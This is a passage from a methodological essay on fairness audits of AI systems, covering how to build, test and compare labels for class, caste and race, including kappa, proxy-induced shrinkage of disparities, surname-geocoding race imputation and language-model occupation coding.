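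They also describe how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race in 2013 to detect disparities in car lending. This shows that regulators find imputation useful, but industry critics disputed the method's validity, and the case provides little evidence about gender.

Dong and Wang's case studies suggest that validity depends heavily on the task. A computer-generated picture of a doctor has no gender identity, so it can only have a perceived gender. Face-reading software is a poor way to measure women's screen time in films, because audiences also hear voices and notice how characters address each other. They think identifying the actors and looking up their biographies would probably work better.

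Dong and Wang's argument is weakest where it separates harm from validity. They quote Os Keyes, who considers a trans-inclusive system for assigning gender without consent a contradiction in terms. Dong and Wang agree about the harm but deny that it makes every group result useless. Yet they also accept Jacobs and Wallach's view that the consequences of using a measurement are part of its validity. "Illegitimate but valid" can then only mean that a result is accurate and useful enough to justify the harm, and a trans applicant might reasonably judge that differently from an auditor.

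Dong and Wang also discuss a practical objection from Vagrant Gautam and colleagues that testing a gender-guessing system requires self-reported data. Such data is often missing in the cases where evaluators resort to guessing. Dong and Wang suggest asking recruiters what gender they perceive from a name or CV. This should work if a recruiter makes the decision, but if a language model does, recruiters' impressions may not match what the model infers, as Llama's guesses about race showed.

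Much of this also applies to class. An evaluator could ask recruiters what class background a CV suggests, keep the answers as probabilities and report only group results. The first premise applies less well, because few people think a solicitor has the final say on whether she is middle class, and an official classification based on jobs would make little sense if she did.

### Signalling caste

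Caste is a hereditary ranking of groups, mainly in South Asia, which families maintain by marrying within their own group. The traditional scheme has four *varnas*: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", and Adivasi communities fall outside and below it.

In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five language models apply this ranking when they judge marriage prospects. They took 200 anonymized profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, combining five caste labels with five income brackets. The prompt asked for ratings out of 10 from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste and gender who "comes from a traditional family".

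GPT-5 nano's estimated ratings for women's social acceptance, with the rest of the profile held constant, included these:

| Woman's caste | Brahmin man's point of view | Dalit man's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 9.76 | 5.76 |
| Kshatriya | 7.08 | 6.10 |
| Vaishya | 6.90 | 6.11 |
| Shudra | 6.56 | 6.67 |
| Dalit | 6.45 | 9.57 |

Most of the gap between Brahmin and Dalit women comes from a preference for the same caste. For the Brahmin man, a Kshatriya woman scores 2.68 points below a Brahmin woman, and a Dalit woman scores only another 0.63 points lower.

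Caste mattered much more than income here, since women in the lowest income bracket scored only 0.27 points lower than those in the highest. Naik and colleagues conclude that income does not meaningfully offset caste, which fits the results for social acceptance better than those for marital stability. When the model rated men for stability, those in the lowest bracket scored 1.11 points lower, and a Kshatriya man scored 0.95 lower than a Brahmin man from a Brahmin woman's point of view. An evaluation in India therefore needs separate labels for caste and economic position, which *IndiCASA* (2025), a dataset for testing bias in Indian contexts, also provides.

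The prompt limits what the ratings can show. By one estimate, only about 5% of Indian marriages in 2012 were between castes, so a model that had merely learned how traditional families choose spouses would give similar ratings. The ratings are good evidence of what a matchmaking service built on these models might do, but much weaker evidence of how the models would treat a Dalit user who asked for career advice.

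The five labels also omit Adivasi communities and the many sub-castes into which the varnas divide, and they differ from the categories in Indian law and policy, such as Scheduled Castes and Other Backward Classes. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a study of reducing bias in models, instead uses the names of particular castes, including Bania, Valmiki and Chamar. A model might respond differently to "Chamar" and "Dalit", just as models respond differently to different cues for race.

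Vedula and colleagues signalled caste through indirect cues, such as wearing a *janeu*, a sacred thread, to indicate a Brahmin. Their questions describe two people and ask, for example, which of them is the criminal, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". A bias score of 1 means that a model always picks the stereotyped answer, and 0 means that it shows no overall leaning.

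When prompts implied caste without stating it, eight open models had an average bias score of 0.60, the highest for any category in the study. Stating the caste did not always remove the bias; Llama 3.1 8B still scored 0.48. For socioeconomic status, the average was 0.03 when the prompt stated it and 0.43 when it was only implied. An evaluator who used only explicit labels would have found almost no bias by socioeconomic status.

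The janeu is not specific to Brahmins, since members of some other upper castes also wear it, and most people who wear it are men. Only ten annotators, all based in India, checked the caste cues, and the researchers do not report the annotators' castes. If most were upper-caste, their agreement may not show whether Dalits would recognize the same cues.

Cues for Dalits could be harder to find. A stigmatized job such as cleaning sewers might suggest caste, but it would also suggest poverty. The cues for status have a similar weakness. One cue for a poor person is "is homeless", but most poor people have homes, so a model's response to that cue may be weak evidence of how the model treats poor people.

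### What sets class apart

People change class more easily than race or caste, and many of the senior officials in the Cabinet Office's pilot had changed class. The choice between classifying people by their current position and by their origin therefore matters for class but rarely arises for caste.

Race is not entirely fixed either. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that Americans who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves as members of a darker-skinned group. If so, an evaluator who controls for employment could remove part of the racial difference she wants to measure.

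Self-identification, the usual advice for race and gender, is less reliable for class. Many people resist class labels, and others, like some of the Cabinet Office's respondents, place themselves in a different class than a sociologist would. Their answers still matter if the suspected harm depends on identity, but they are a poor substitute for facts about jobs or wealth.

Legal protection for class is also patchy:

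- **United States.** Hanna and colleagues list the protected classes as race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. Class is missing, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does forbid lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance.
- **United Kingdom.** The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, and class is not one of them. The Act also contains a duty on public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage, which Scotland and Wales have brought into force. It does not let an individual sue for class discrimination.
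- **European Union.** The Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "social origin", "property" and "birth". It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The main directives on equal treatment at work cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not class.

A class disparity can still have legal consequences if it falls mainly on a protected group. If a CV screener's preference for polo excludes far more Black applicants than White ones, the excluded Black applicants may have a claim for indirect racial discrimination. A court may then have to decide how closely polo is tied to race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that what counts as a proxy for race is a normative and political question, which technical methods alone can't answer.

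The gap in the law also affects what data an evaluator can find. Andrus and Villeneuve report that organizations generally collect demographic data only after a law or company standard has defined discrimination in a narrow, enforceable way. Class often has no such definition, so an evaluator may have to create the first labels, with no earlier ones to check them against.

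## Testing a label before using it

An evaluator can test a label before she runs the AI system. She needs a sample of people she can classify, and some facts about them that did not go into the label. Because she has no disparities yet, she can't choose the label that makes the system look best.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Classify the same people twice and count how often the result changes.
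2. Cross-tabulate the label with a rival measure.
3. Check how closely the label follows age, race, gender and region.
4. Check whether it predicts an outcome that she did not use to build it.
5. Repeat these checks for each country and each large group of people.
6. Ask some of the people whether their classification makes sense to them.

### Classifying the same people twice

*Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* (2026) twice surveyed 1,195 adults in England who kept the same job between surveys. Respondents chose their own occupation code with a search tool and described their jobs in writing for office staff to code.

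The office coders agreed with one another on the four-digit code 95.1% of the time. But when people described the same job again in the second survey, office coding gave the same code only 73.7% of the time, and the search tool did so 60% of the time.

Much of the instability in a class label seems to come from how people describe their jobs. An evaluator who only asks two colleagues to code the same CVs will miss this and overestimate the label's reliability, so she should also collect the job information twice if she can. She should count changes of class separately from changes of occupation code, because many occupations share a class and a new code often leaves the class unchanged.

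### Comparing two labels for 1,000 people

Suppose she classifies 1,000 people by occupation and by cultural capital, with two groups for each:

| | High cultural capital | Low cultural capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Routine | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If she treats "professional" and "high cultural capital" as two ways of saying "higher class", the labels agree about 800 people, or 80%.

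Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Half of the people are professionals and half have high cultural capital, so if the two labels were unrelated, she would expect 250 people in each of the four cells. The labels would then agree on 500 people, or 50%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

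κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The labels agree on 300 more people than they would by chance, and perfect agreement would be 500 more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one group is small. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example in which two observers each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 cases. They agree on 68 cases, which is exactly what chance would produce, so kappa is 0. Similarly, two unrelated labels that each put 6% of people in an elite would agree on about 89% of people, because most people would be outside the elite on both.

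Some researchers use a variant of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) calls it particularly suitable when some categories are much larger than others. But it would give York's two observers a score of 0.36, even though their answers are unrelated. An evaluator can avoid the dispute over which version to use by publishing the full table, so that readers can calculate either one.

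### Error or a different construct

Whether a kappa of 0.6 is a bad result depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If both are meant to measure occupational class, at least one label is wrong about each of the 200 people on whom they disagree. If one is meant to measure employment relations and the other cultural resources, some disagreement is expected, since a cleaner can love opera, and perfect agreement would make the second label redundant.

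Jacobs and Wallach recognize part of this problem, quoting political scientists who observe that people distrust a new measure if it differs from the established one and find it unnecessary if it does not. They answer that a new measure should differ only slightly, and for good reasons. That works when people agree on what a construct means, but for class it would favour whichever measure became established first, which in Britain is NS-SEC. Savage and colleagues built their model because they thought occupational measures missed something, so they would hope to find a large difference from NS-SEC.

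The evaluator can first calculate how much disagreement random error could cause. Suppose both labels measure the same thing, and each is wrong about 11% of people at random. They would agree about 80% of the time, because both would be right for 79% of people (0.89 × 0.89) and both wrong for 1% (0.11 × 0.11). Random error alone could therefore explain all the disagreement in the table.

The first step of the procedure helps check this. If the error rate were 11%, classifying people twice under the same label would also give the same result only about 80% of the time. If the two results instead match 96% of the time, the error rate is about 2%, and random error explains only about four of the 20 points of disagreement. This check misses any mistake that occurs both times. For example, if a form never asks about self-employment, a self-employed plumber will get the same wrong class twice.

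Next, she can look at who the 200 people are. If 80 of the 100 professionals with low cultural capital are under 35, her questions about culture may be measuring age, which was also a problem with the seven-class model. A label based on house prices may reflect region, because a small flat in London can cost more than a large house elsewhere.

Some correlation between class labels and facts such as age is expected, but if an evaluator could guess 95% of people's labels from their age alone, she would have no good way to tell a class disparity from an age disparity.

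### What outcomes can settle

Outcomes that she did not use to build either label can often separate error from a real difference in meaning. Suppose she asks the same 1,000 people whether an employer cut their hours at short notice last year. She also asks recruiters to guess from each CV whether the person had a privileged upbringing. The results are:

| Group | People | Employer cut their hours | Recruiters guessed a privileged upbringing |
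|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, high cultural capital | 400 | 5% | 60% |
| Professional, low cultural capital | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| Routine, high cultural capital | 100 | 25% | 60% |
| Routine, low cultural capital | 400 | 25% | 20% |

Occupation predicts cut hours and cultural capital predicts the recruiters' guesses, so the labels appear to measure different things.

Random error would have produced a different pattern. If both labels measured the same underlying class and were equally prone to error, each mixed group would contain about as many higher-class as lower-class people. Both mixed groups would then fall midway between the other two, at about 15% for cut hours and 40% for the guesses.

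Real results may be less clear because some outcomes depend on both job and culture. If each improved health by the same amount, the mixed groups would fall midway on health, just as they would with random error. The exam results that Connelly and colleagues used did little to separate the two kinds of label, because both kinds predicted them about equally well.

The mixed groups might also match their occupation on every outcome tested. In that case, the cultural label could be a poor measure of occupational class, or a good measure of something that doesn't affect those outcomes. Testing more outcomes might help, but the evaluator can never test them all.

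A clear result, like the one in the table, doesn't settle which label should be called "class". A follower of Goldthorpe could accept every number and still say that the recruiters are responding to status rather than class. For the law firm's CV screener, the evaluator can leave that dispute open and choose the cultural label, because it predicts the impression she suspects the software reproduces.

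### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two labels can also agree because they come from the same source. Someone who exaggerates the status of her job in a questionnaire may also exaggerate how much she reads, which would make occupation and cultural capital look more closely related than they are.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. The researcher measures at least two constructs, which they called traits, by at least two methods each, and then correlates everything with everything else. In this invented example, an evaluator measures people's jobs and cultural capital by questionnaire, and also has a trained coder judge both from CVs:

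| | Job, questionnaire | Culture, questionnaire | Job, CV | Culture, CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Culture, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Job, CV | 0.75 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Culture, CV | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

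Campbell and Fiske's main test is whether two measures of the same construct correlate more strongly with each other than either does with measures of anything else. The two job measures pass because their correlation of 0.75 is higher than either one's correlation with any other measure.

The two measures of culture fail the test because they correlate at only 0.35, whereas culture and job correlate at 0.65 when both are measured from the CV. Perhaps the coder inferred culture from job, for example by assuming that a barrister likes opera. The evaluator should not use the CV measure of culture until she has checked this, although the questionnaire measure may still be sound.

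She has to decide that job and culture are separate constructs before she can read the matrix this way. Someone who thinks both are signs of class would want their questionnaire measures to correlate strongly, and would find 0.45 disappointing. The matrix can expose a bad method for measuring a contested category, but people must still agree on which constructs are distinct.

### Other groups and countries

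A label can work well on average and badly for one group. If the 1,000 people were half men and half women, and both labels split each sex evenly between the classes, an overall kappa of 0.6 could be the average of 0.75 for men and 0.45 for women. The evaluator should repeat the checks within each group.

Occupation codes cause particular trouble across countries. In *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) compared the codes interviewers gave to 1,000 survey responses with the codes senior officials at the national statistics agency gave to the same responses. The interviewers chose the same four-digit code as the officials only about 51% of the time.

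Better coding would solve only part of this problem. Rossow and colleagues point out that the international classification is not tailored to Zambia, where much work is informal and one person may do several jobs at once. A woman who farms, sells vegetables and sews for neighbours has no single correct code. A chatbot company that classifies users by main occupation may therefore have a more meaningful label in Britain than in Zambia, even if its coders make no mistakes.

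### Asking people whether it makes sense

The last step can reveal mistakes that no table would, such as a "manager" who manages no one else. But people's approval is weak evidence that a label is right. In the English study of the search tool, 97.2% of respondents said their chosen code described their job fairly or very well, yet only 64.7% of the codes matched the office's. Several codes can sound right to someone who has not read the rules for telling them apart.

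Disapproval of a class label is also hard to interpret, because many people resist being assigned to a class at all. The evaluator will learn more by asking about the facts behind the label. A question such as "We assumed that you don't supervise anyone. Is that right?" has a definite answer. Asking "Are you working class?" tests the label only if it is meant to measure identity.

### Letting a language model assign the label

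Researchers increasingly use language models to classify people and texts, and an evaluator with thousands of CVs will be tempted to do the same. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 50 tasks, in 27 papers, where researchers had prompted a model to measure a social concept.

The researchers reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks, and checked only one aspect of validity for 28 of the other 42. By far the most common check was agreement with another measure, usually human labels.

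Some of these checks were very limited. In one case, the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts, so a class that made up 6% of the posts would appear about three times in the sample. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, but they had not validated the tool for six of those tasks. Human labels need checking too. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that people often rate computer-written text using vague instructions, so a model's ratings can match theirs without measuring what the researcher intended.

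In 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers named the concept with only a word or short phrase and did not define it. Human coders may share an understanding of the concept from their training, but Desai and colleagues argue that a model's understanding comes from an opaque mixture of its training data and belongs to no particular school of thought. An evaluator who asks a model for each applicant's "class" may therefore never find out whether the labels follow Goldthorpe's definition or Bourdieu's. Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers write a precise definition and label some of the data by hand, partly because disagreements between human coders help to sharpen the definition.

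Official occupation codes avoid much of this problem because they come with written definitions. Language models can apply these codes better than busy interviewers. In the Zambian study, models chose the same code as the senior officials 60% to 63% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the interviewers did. The cheapest model, GPT-5 Nano, cost $1.07 per 1,000 responses.

Langezaal and colleagues got less accurate results from Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They gave it 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in East Asia. It matched the experts' four-digit code 42.6% of the time, while human coding centres had agreed with one another 51% to 56% of the time.

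The model classified 69.8% of professionals correctly but only 13.6% of managers and senior officials. The classification separates directors of large firms from managers of small ones, and the descriptions rarely gave the size of the company. A larger model would probably do better overall, but it would need to look up the company to fix this. An evaluator who used such codes to study an elite could miss many of its members.

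Several researchers have found that the information people give matters more than the choice of model. *Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026) tested different models, prompts and occupation descriptions in 119 experiments on German survey data. Rewriting the occupation descriptions changed accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points, but respondents' descriptions of their own work mattered more than any of these choices. *SOCbot* (2026) addresses this by having a model ask follow-up questions during the interview, and reports reliability comparable to that of trained coders.

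Follow-up questions don't help with existing records. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of public discussion about ChatGPT, used a model to infer occupations from social media profiles. When two of its authors checked 200 users, they could identify an occupation for only 66. A class label based on such profiles would cover only people whose profiles reveal their occupation.

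Automated coding can also treat groups differently, which is a serious fault in a fairness evaluation. German job titles usually have a male and a female form, such as *Autor* and *Autorin* for "author". Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave both forms of 39 titles to five models that suggest occupation codes. The two forms produced different lists of five suggestions for 54% to 82% of the titles, depending on the model and the reference text. The lists often differed in only some entries, and for most models the correct code appeared about as often for the male form as for the female form. OpenAI's model, however, was up to 18 points more likely to include the correct code for the female form. With so few titles, some of these gaps could be due to chance.

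High overall agreement with human coders can hide differences in how a model assigns labels. Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight language models with human coders on 3,200 answers to open survey questions. The models agreed with the human consensus 82% to 97% of the time on individual categories. But they assigned 67% more categories per answer than the humans, and agreed less with the humans for some demographic groups. Soria warns that researchers could report patterns that the human coding does not support.

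Models may be better suited to measuring how society perceives a job. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, de Vries, Hill and Ruis prompted models to produce four scales of occupational prestige and compared them with scales based on human ratings. They concluded that valid measures were possible, with some important limitations. An evaluator could use a similar method to estimate the class that a CV suggests to readers.

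An evaluator should not use the model she is evaluating to assign class labels. Suppose a CV-screening model wrongly associates beekeeping with the upper class and raises beekeepers' scores. If the same model assigns the labels, it will also label beekeepers as upper-class, and she will report a class disparity that may have nothing to do with the applicants' backgrounds or with how recruiters would see them.

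## Calculating and reporting disparities under more than one label

An evaluator who keeps two labels after testing them will usually get two different disparities when she compares the AI system's results between groups. Some of the difference is a statistical effect of mislabeling, because putting people in the wrong groups tends to make the groups look more alike than they are.

### How misplaced people shrink a disparity

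Take the 1,000 people from the last section: 400 professionals with high cultural capital, 100 professionals with low, 100 routine workers with high and 400 routine workers with low. Suppose a CV screener selects 60% of people with high cultural capital and 40% of the rest, and ignores their jobs. The disparity by cultural capital is 20 points. An evaluator who knows only their occupations will find these selection rates:

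- Professionals: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- Routine workers: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

Her disparity is 12 points, though she has made no mistake in calculating it.

There is a general rule for this. Call the grouping that the system responds to the target (here, cultural capital), and the label that the evaluator has the proxy (here, occupation). Two shares describe how well the proxy matches the target:

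- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the proxy's higher group who belong in the target's higher group. Here it is 400 of the 500 professionals, or 0.8.
- The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of the proxy's lower group who belong in the target's lower group. Here it is 400 of the 500 routine workers, also 0.8.

If the system selects a share *p* of the target's higher group and *q* of its lower group, the evaluator will see these rates:

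- Higher proxy group: PPV × *p* + (1 − PPV) × *q*
- Lower proxy group: (1 − NPV) × *p* + NPV × *q*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed disparity = (*p* − *q*) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the example, that is 20 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 12 points. The same rule applies to the deprived district in an earlier section, where 40% of residents were poor and 90% of people elsewhere were not. The factor was 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3, so a 20-point disparity by poverty became 6 points by district.

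Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved a version of this rule and used it to set disparity limits for developers. If the factor is 0.6 and a company wants to keep the true disparity within 10 points, it must keep the disparity measured with its proxy within 6 points. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the factor is zero. The proxy contains no information about the target, and any system that ignores the proxy will look fair.

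A label can be right about most people and still have a low factor if one group is small. Suppose 6% of applicants belong to an elite, and a label correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, it classifies 148 as elite, of whom only 54 are. The PPV is about 0.36 and the NPV about 0.99, so a true disparity of 20 points will be measured as about 7 points.

### When the system responds to both labels

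The rule assumes that the proxy makes no difference to people in the same target group. A system may break this assumption. Suppose another screener rewards cultural capital but also gives extra credit for routine jobs, perhaps because the employer wants to recruit from them. It selects these shares of each group:

| | High cultural capital | Low cultural capital | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 48% | 28% | 44% |
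| Routine | 60% | 40% | 44% |
| Everyone | 50.4% | 37.6% | 44% |

The disparity by occupation is zero, so an audit by occupation would pass this screener. Yet within each occupation, people with high cultural capital are 20 points more likely to get through. The two preferences cancel out because most professionals have high cultural capital. The formula can't recover the disparity by cultural capital, since zero divided by 0.6 is zero.

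*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a system can treat two proxy groups equally and still treat the true groups unequally, even if the proxy is the best available guess at each person's group.

The overall disparity by cultural capital in this table is 12.8 points, less than the 20 points within each occupation. Both figures are correct, but only the second compares how the screener treats people with the same kind of job. Readers can calculate either figure if an evaluator publishes all four cells with the number of people in each.

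### Guessing race from names and addresses

A bad label can also exaggerate a disparity. Most of the evidence concerns race, because American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race outside mortgage lending. Regulators have had to estimate it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

Like LinkedIn's method, BISG combines surname and location. Suppose that 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White, and that the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.01% of the country's Black residents and 0.04% of its White ones. The probability that the applicant is Black is

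(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04) = 0.27

This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near each other.

An auditor can turn such probabilities into a disparity in two ways. She can assign each person to a group whenever the probability passes some threshold, or she can count each person fractionally, here as 0.27 Black and 0.73 White. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared the two methods. One of their invented lenders approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people of race A and 30 of race B, and the poor one has the reverse. The other lender also prefers the rich neighbourhood, but within each neighbourhood it approves race B 10 points more often than race A. The last column below applies their fractional method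 to the same cases:

| Lender | True disparity | Assigning everyone to the local majority | Counting people fractionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also favours race B within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Correcting the 100-point disparity with the formula would make the estimate worse. PPV and NPV are both 0.7 here, so the auditor would divide by 0.4 and report an impossible disparity of 250 points. The formula assumes that the lender responds to race and that neighbourhood only reflects race, but this lender responds to neighbourhood.

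Fractional counting assumes the opposite, that people with the same surname and neighbourhood get the same results whatever their race. If every combination of race and neighbourhood contains some people, both assumptions can hold only when there is no disparity. An auditor therefore has to know something about how the system works before choosing a method.

Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that included the applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from location alone because the public data contained no surnames. Assigning people to groups overstated the disparities between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting people fractionally understated those disparities. Raising the threshold for assignment from 50% to 90% made the overstatement larger and increased the share of applicants left without a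 group from 6.5% to 63%. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) likewise concludes that fractional counting will often understate a disparity.

More recent work shows that one method can err in both directions on the same data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race when they registered. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and location, and compared how much more than White voters each group would pay per month:

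| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows the disparities we would measure using guessed race if premiums depended only on self-reported race. In that case, misclassification shrinks every disparity, as in the formula. But with the real premiums, using guessed race overstated the disparity for Black voters by 29% and understated it for Asian voters by 14%.

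This is likely because both the errors and the premiums depend on location. The method tends to assign people to the largest racial group in their area. It is more likely to label a Black voter White in a mostly White area, so the voters it labels Black are concentrated in areas where insurance costs more. After controlling for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimates still differed, with a disparity for Black voters of $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by guessed race.

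These premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so the data probably exaggerate how much location affects what drivers actually pay. The result still suggests that measuring class by neighbourhood can overstate the disparity between poor and rich applicants when a lender uses postcodes, because the label and the lender rely on the same information.

Xin and colleagues recommend using such estimates as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. Another option is to report a range. According to Xin and colleagues, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that a proxy can generally determine only the range of possible disparities, not a single figure.

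The ranges can be very wide. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the second CV screener selects 44% of professionals and 44% of routine workers, and that 80% of professionals and 20% of routine workers have high cultural capital. Anywhere from 120 to all 220 of the professionals it selects could have high cultural capital, as could anywhere from 0 to 100 of the 220 routine workers it selects. The disparity by cultural capital could therefore range from 40 percentage points in favour of people with high cultural capital to 40 percentage points against them.

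### Corrections need a right answer

To correct a disparity for errors in a label, an evaluator has to know how often the label is wrong. For this she needs a *reference standard*, a trusted measure she can apply to at least some of the same people. The full NS-SEC method can be the reference standard for a label based on job codes alone, because both are meant to measure the same thing.

Researchers who study race usually treat self-report as the reference standard, as Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) do in *De-Biasing the Bias*, a paper on medical algorithms. They show that an auditor can't calculate the error in a proxy-based disparity without knowing people's true groups. To compare missed diagnoses, for example, the auditor would need to know how inaccurate the guesses about race were among the patients the algorithm missed and, separately, among those it caught. Wastvedt and colleagues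 suggest trying a range of plausible errors and reporting the resulting range of disparities.

Even this method assumes that each person has a true group. For class, people disagree about which measure would reveal it. Go back to the first screener, with disparities of 20 points by cultural capital and 12 by occupation:

- A follower of Bourdieu might treat cultural capital as the truth and occupation as a faulty measure of it. She corrects the occupational figure to 12 / 0.6 = 20 points.
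- A follower of Goldthorpe might treat occupation as the truth and cultural capital as the faulty measure. He corrects the cultural figure to 20 / 0.6 = 33 points, even though the disparity by occupation is 12.

His correction fails because this screener responds to cultural capital and not to occupation. He could not learn this from the figures for cultural capital alone, but he could from the figures for all four combinations of cultural capital and occupation. In both occupations, the screener selects 60% of people with high cultural capital and 40% of the rest.

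Some algorithms, including one that Lamy and colleagues use, estimate a label's error rates from the faulty labels alone. They don't help with a contested category, because they also assume a true group behind the label. An evaluator can still correct errors within one concept, such as missing employment status in an occupational label, but should report the disparity under a different concept as a separate result.

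### Broad groups or narrow ones

Whichever label she uses, the evaluator has to decide how finely to divide it. Narrow groups give noisy results. If an elite makes up 6% of 1,000 people, it has 60 members. When the system selects about half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.127

or about 13 points either way. A system could select the elite 10 points more often than everyone else, and the evaluator would be unable to distinguish this from chance. To reduce the margin to 5 points she would need about 384 members of the elite, and so about 6,400 people in all unless she recruited extra members of that group.

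More groups also mean more comparisons. Seven classes make 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if the system treated every class alike.

Broad groups, by contrast, can average away a real disparity, as in the earlier case of clerical and self-employed applicants. The best evidence on the size of this effect concerns race. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They trained models to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would need intensive care or die, or would return within three days. They compared the models' performance across four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and across 26 narrower ones, such as Korean, Cape Verdean and Brazilian.

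Three outcomes and four performance measures gave 12 comparisons. In nine of them, performance varied more between the narrow groups within a broad group than between the broad groups. For example, the models did worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. The hospital counted Brazilians as White, but they were only 820 of about 126,000 White patients, so their results barely affected the White average.

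Chance could have produced some of this variation. To check, Movva and colleagues reduced the broad groups to the average size of the narrow ones and compared them again. The narrow groups still varied more in the same nine cases. Movva and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

The study covers one hospital, and about 80% of patients gave only a broad category. Those patients formed their own "narrow" groups, which may be as mixed as the broad ones. The study also doesn't show how much broad classes hide. It does show that 26 groups can be worth having when there are hundreds of thousands of records. With 1,000 people, an evaluator would do better to use a few broad classes and add a narrow one only if she suspects a particular harm to that group, in which case she should collect extra data on it.

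If she finds no clear disparity for a small group, she should publish the margin of error. A finding of no disparity means little if the test could have missed a 13-point disparity. Tests with invented applicants avoid part of this problem because she can generate as many elite profiles as she likes, but 1,000 profiles that use the same ten hobbies still test only those ten hobbies.

### A reporting form

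Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain fully how they chose and measured their categories when they publish results. For a contested category, a short form could do most of this. Here it is for the second screener, with an invented number of exclusions:

| | Main label | Comparison label |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Cultural resources that bring advantage | Current position in employment relations |
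| Label | High or low cultural capital, split at the middle score | Professional or routine occupation |
| Source | Applicants' answers to a questionnaire | Job details on the application form |
| Exclusions | 150 of 1,150 applicants, who skipped the questionnaire or had no job that fitted either group | The same 150 people |
| Disparity | 13 points (± 6) | 0 points (± 6) |
| Disparity within the other label's groups | 20 points in each (± 10 or 11) | 12 points in favour of routine workers in each (± 10 or 11) |
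| Claim | The screener selects fewer applicants with low cultural capital | The screener selects the two occupational groups equally often overall |

The evaluator should complete the first three rows, choose the main label and set her rule for exclusions before she sees any results.

Readers who know where the labels came from know what kind of error to expect. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, asking people directly probably gives the most accurate labels, but many people don't answer. Paying others to label people leaves fewer gaps but produces more mistakes. Inferring labels with software is cheap at scale but introduces its own biases.

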